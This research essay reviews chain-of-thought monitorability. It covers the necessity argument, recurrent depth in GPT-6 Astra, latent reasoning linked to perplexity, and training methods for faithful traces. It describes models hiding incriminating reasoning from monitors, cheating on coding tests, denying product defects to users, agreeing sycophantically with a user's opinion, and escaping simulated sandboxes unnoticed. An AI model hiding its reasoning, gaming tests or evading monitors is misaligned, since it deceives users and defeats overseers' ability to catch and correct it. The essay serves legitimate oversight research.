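Reorganising a long, disorganised trace may not help readers find its errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, including a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. Some traces contained a single planted error. Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they were better at finding and locating errors in the plain chains. With the formats they preferred, they also raised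 more false alarms on correct traces, and had high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to check it.

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had more success with interactive diagrams. Their software uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the lines of a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and to summarize each one. In a study with 18 people, the diagrams helped participants describe the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did.

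The strategy here is the one written in the trace, and Felder and colleagues say they make no claim about how accurately a trace represents the model's underlying process. In one of their examples, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet and R1 has to work out how much more she needs. It reaches the answer, $5, early, then recalculates it, rereads the question and sets up an equation. Gemini's summary describes the model as having "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". That is a fair description of the text, but on a problem this easy, R1 may have settled on $5 before it began any of the checks. A reader couldn't tell from the diagram whether it had, even if they understood the diagram perfectly.

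## When the written steps have to carry the computation

Most of the experiments so far used questions that a model could have answered without writing anything, so the trace may have played no part in the answer. Some tasks are too long to solve that way, and a model that solves one must do part of the work in the text. This is the best reason anyone has given for trusting a trace, but its strength depends on how much a network can compute before it writes anything.

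### A calculation too long for one pass

Take the number 7 and a list of 200 digits that begins 3, 8, 1, 6, 2. At each step, square the current number, add the next digit, and keep only the last two digits of the result:

$$x_{k+1}=(x_k^2+d_k)\bmod 100$$

The first step gives 49 + 3 = 52. The second gives 2,704 + 8 = 2,712, which becomes 12. The next three give 45, 31 and 63. Anyone working this way has to finish each step before starting the next.

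Suppose a network has 100 layers and needs at least one layer per step. A single pass covers at most 100 steps, so the network can't reach the 200th number before it starts to write. If it writes each number as it goes (52, then 12, then 45), no pass has to do more than one step. Dots couldn't replace the numbers, because a dot doesn't record what the network has just worked out.

However, the network could take a shortcut, because the current number has only 100 possible values. It could work out what the first two steps do to each value, do the same for each later pair of steps at the same time, and then combine the results. Blocks of two steps become blocks of four, then eight, and eight rounds cover all 200 steps. Each block needs a table of 100 results, which is a lot of work, but the network can do most of it in parallel. Keeping ten digits instead of two would make the tables far too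 large. Whether a task needs written steps therefore depends on the quickest method available to the network, which may not be the one a person would use.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues base a safety argument on this limit. They hold that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second is an empirical claim about models that learned to write from human text. They add that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably take enough planning that a model would need this memory. A monitor, an automated system that reads traces and flags suspicious ones, could then catch the planning.

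Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of writing out reasoning from propensity, which is a model's tendency to write out reasoning it could have done internally. Monitors can use propensity too, but it is less dependable because a change in training might remove it. They say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from each.

The distinction helps explain the poor results of hint tests. A model can follow a hint that states the answer without writing out any steps, so the share of traces that mention the hint measures propensity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they fail hint tests. The necessity argument predicts this, because a model's failure to mention a hint, such as a professor's opinion, is poor evidence about its traces on tasks that it can't do without writing. The probe studies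 also fit the argument, since they found early answers more often on easy questions than on hard ones.

But the argument shows only that some information must pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace on a hard task could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating reasoning stays inside the network. *astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, compares this to someone plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read their notebook. The plotter can still use it to write down train times and leave out the purpose of the journey. Similarly, a model may need to write out a long calculation but not its reason for choosing that calculation. The written calculation would then be faithful, but it would not show the reader why the model chose it.

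### Do the words mean what they appear to mean?

Levy and colleagues agree that the tokens carry the computation forward but deny that this makes them an explanation. They call the tokens "state", the computing term for the stored information a process needs to continue. State doesn't have to record the steps that produced it, and different computations can produce the same state.

Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates Catalan numbers but adds 10 to every number it writes. In another example, the program calculates two terms at a time and writes only the second, which would reduce the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 to 1, 5, 42. Every number in the shorter list is correct, but half the results are missing. The researchers also suggest that even a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might be code for something other than reconsidering.

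The 200-step calculation can distinguish the two views. Suppose a model writes 45 and somebody changes it to 46. If the model uses the figure as an ordinary number, it should continue with 22 and 86. If it continues with 31 and 63, it got the original value elsewhere, by recalculating it or reading it from another part of the text. A simple code, such as adding 10 to every number, would also be visible because the written arithmetic would be wrong in a regular way.

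Another test is to give a different model the first half of the trace and only the remaining digits, so that it can't start over. If the second model doesn't share a private code with the first, it can continue correctly only if the ordinary meaning of the text is enough. Rewording the trace tests whether information is hidden in the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording hardly affected accuracy, but they tested only short traces from a 2023 model.

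On a task like this, a long run of correct steps suggests that the steps have their ordinary meaning, because a private code would be unlikely to also form 200 correct calculations by chance. The maze models that learned to write irrelevant searches don't contradict this, because a simple program could detect that their steps didn't fit the maze. Even if every step is correct, the trace may be incomplete, and its wording may carry extra information.

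Levy and colleagues themselves accept that the ordinary reading could be right. They suggest that training on human language may lead models to use words in line with their meaning, since an elaborate code would take more computation. Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning could make traces drift away from readable English. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong this tendency is and whether it will last.

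### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Researchers who study oversight usually ask for less than a faithful trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace that omits most of the computation may still reveal that a model is cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier evaluation, found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

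In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor through its trace than its predecessors. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

Much of the alarm concerned reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth" (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*), a technique in which the network runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. A block of 20 layers that runs three times can do up to 60 layers' worth of dependent steps, so recurrent depth relaxes the limit that the necessity argument depends on. Korbak and colleagues had warned that designs of this general kind might not need to put their reasoning into words at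 all.

According to *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI replied that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that the damage to monitorability is minimal. It attributed the decline in monitorability to greater capability, not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the trace. The essay argues that the decline is too large for greater capability to explain. UK AISI had estimated that Astra, without writing any steps, could solve mathematics problems that take a human about 30 minutes. According to the essay, the expected figure given Astra's general abilities is 5 to 9 minutes.

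The objection shows that the past trend doesn't explain the result, but it doesn't establish what does. UK AISI had limited time for testing and noted that contamination might have inflated its estimate. If the test problems, or very similar ones, were in Astra's training data, the model could, like the second pen model, have recalled answers without calculating them. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode in which Astra answers without reasoning.

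Astra also writes shorter traces, which leaves a monitor less to read. The traces could be shorter even if the words still mean the same thing. A network that can do four steps of the 200-step calculation in one pass needs to write only every fourth number, just as the Catalan program writes only every second term, and each number it writes may still be accurate.

Recent models can also control the content of their traces better than earlier ones, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks it couldn't do without writing out the steps. If that is right, the necessity argument still holds for such tasks, but there are now fewer of them.

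### Reasoning without a trace

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what makes the condition fail. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control one. They linked the first ability to pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

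$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network gave each actual next token $t_i$ in a text of $N$ tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a network that gave each of these tokens a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a written trace, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. They call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

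The link probably exists because people often write down results without their working. To predict the next word after "seven boxes of twelve pens, less thirty, leaves", a network has to reach 54 in a single pass. Pretraining therefore rewards the ability to compute without written steps, which the necessity argument assumes is limited. If this is the main cause, developers can't prevent the decline just by keeping reinforcement learning away from the content of the trace.

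draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of the correlation and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures. A correlation across models can't settle the cause alone, because newer models tend to differ from older ones in size, data and design as well as perplexity.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra, working without written steps, solved problems that would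 take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the earlier models tested.

These minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, not how many dependent steps it takes. A student may spend 35 of the 40 minutes looking for the right idea and five carrying it out. A network that recognises the idea at once may need only a short chain of steps. The result therefore shows that a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether a model needed its trace, but not that Astra could do the 200-step calculation without writing. Claude Opus 4.8 is a simpler example of that poor fit, since it hardly needs written steps for multi-digit multiplication.

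A better test is to run the same model on the same kind of problem without a trace. If it fails both with no trace and with a row of dots as long as its usual trace, the content of the trace probably matters. If it succeeds, the trace may still have contributed when present, but the necessity argument is no longer a reason to think so.

Actions are also becoming less reliable evidence. UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

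### Training traces to reveal what would change the answer

If fewer tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, developers might train it to write informative traces anyway. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the hint test into a training method. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and then the same question without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question and the model's trace and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the second question.

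The trace passes if the prediction is right. When the cue changed the answer, the trace has to make that clear, and when it didn't, the trace must not suggest that it did. If a trace fails, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it with an explicit account of the cue's influence. Training then makes passing traces more likely and failing ones less likely, without penalising the model for following the cue.

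In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. GPT-OSS-120B, which would otherwise have answered yes, answered no. In its original trace, the model argued that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. After training, it wrote that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, but would adjust its response to match the user's view.

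Hase and Potts measure success with a score that combines two rates:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false-alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies. A simulator that attributed every answer to the cue would have perfect recall but a score of zero, because it would be wrong about every answer the cue didn't affect.

Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The model also disclosed kinds of cues that were not in its training. Instructions alone helped much less. For Qwen3-235B, the best of several prompts asking for faithful reasoning scored 25 points lower than training.

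The method worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a fake comment in the prompt marking one option as incorrect. Training raised the score for these cues only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Yet cues against an answer changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as cues in favour of one, 18% of the time compared with 22%.

The gain was also small, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, when Hase and Potts replaced the cues with closely related questions, such as asking for the least of something where the original asked for the most. On two of the four sets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its traces. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on cues and training on related questions.

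A model that had learned to report its influences in general should have disclosed both kinds of cue. This model seems to have learned a narrower skill, though one that goes beyond repeating a stock confession, since false alarms stayed rare. Training may also have changed how the model reaches its answer. Once it has written that it will adjust its response to match the user's view, that sentence is in the context and can help produce the "no". The trace would then have become more accurate partly because the computation had come to depend on it.

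### Rewarding traces for information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward mutual information between the trace and the output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. With $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the trace and $O$ for the output,

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=H(O\mid X)-H(O\mid X,Z)$$

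$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that, given the same question, a model answers 54 in half its runs and 44 in the other half. Before anyone reads the trace, the uncertainty is one bit. If the trace always reveals the answer, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is one bit. If a reader can use the trace to predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the traces before 54 and 44 are indistinguishable, the mutual information is zero.

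To estimate this in training, the researchers sample $n$ traces and outputs for each prompt. They then compare how probable the model finds each output after its own trace with how probable it finds that output on average after all $n$ traces:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{i,i}}{\tfrac{1}{n}\left(p_{i,1}+p_{i,2}+\dots+p_{i,n}\right)}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability the model assigns to output $i$ after trace $k$, and $L_i$ is the length of that output in tokens. If an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others, the average is 0.3. The output is three times as likely after its own trace as on average, so the trace receives a reward.

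The objective comes from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which used it alongside rewards for completing tasks. The newer method uses no task rewards or monitor feedback, and it concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow a given trace. This discourages the model from raising its reward by giving familiar words a private meaning, a possibility Levy and colleagues raised.

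Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces had become less informative and on other models that nobody had degraded. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model that cheated on tests | Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model that cheated on tests | Cheating that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Support model that hid product defects | Conversations in which it denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
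| Support model that hid product defects | Denials that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Small reasoning model, not degraded | Accuracy in predicting unsafe responses (50% is chance) | 60.5% | 70.2% |

The training changed the first two models' behaviour as well as their traces, so it did more than reveal what they were already doing. The monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining cheating.

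In another experiment, the researchers had first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which made the traces less monitorable. On science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. But monitorability had fallen only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. A language model gave those scores by judging whether each trace was readable and contained all the reasoning needed for the output. A trace that gave a complete argument could therefore score well even if the model had reached its answer another way.

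A version of Du and colleagues' test came closer to measuring which steps matter. It counted the traces in which at least one step shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The share of such traces rose in every comparison, for example from 41.9% to 45.5% on hard science questions. The rises were within the margin of error, and the traces also became longer, which gave them more chances to contain such a step.

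### Does better prediction mean better description?

A higher reward is evidence that the output depends on the trace. The network keeps nothing between passes that it couldn't recompute from the text, so swapping in a different trace shows how that trace affects the output. Anwar and colleagues also exchanged traces between versions of the coding model. They found that most of the model's improvement came from the new traces, and that the old version already tended to write correct code when given them.

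However, a model's output can depend on its trace because of a single line. A trace that says only "The answer is 54" would predict the output perfectly without describing how the model reached it. The third pen model, which relies on an answer key, could also receive a high reward on questions where its answers vary, because the reward measures the link between the trace and the output, not how the model came to write the trace. The first pen model would receive almost no reward for its faithful trace if it answered 54 every time, because there would be no uncertainty to reduce. Anwar and colleagues say they study whether a trace contains a usable signal about what the model will do, not whether it gives a complete account of the computation.

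Counterfactual simulation training addresses part of this gap by testing whether a trace reveals the influence of a cue in the prompt. But two different computations can respond to a cue in the same way, and the same trace would pass the simulator's test for both.

Levy and colleagues expect a tension between the two purposes the text serves under such training, since the notes that best help a model continue a computation may not be the ones that best describe it. The drawbacks have been small so far. Counterfactual simulation training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points, and when it relied on rewriting, the average length of traces almost didn't change.

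Neither study checked its trained traces against an independent reading of how the model had reached its answers. Such a check could find a misreported step like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku's cosine calculation. If the model had added that it was relying on the user's suggested answer of 4, a simulator could have predicted that the model would answer differently without the suggestion. The simulator could also have predicted the output from the line "5 × 0.8 = 4". But the trace would still have presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine, when the model had obtained it by dividing 4 by 5.
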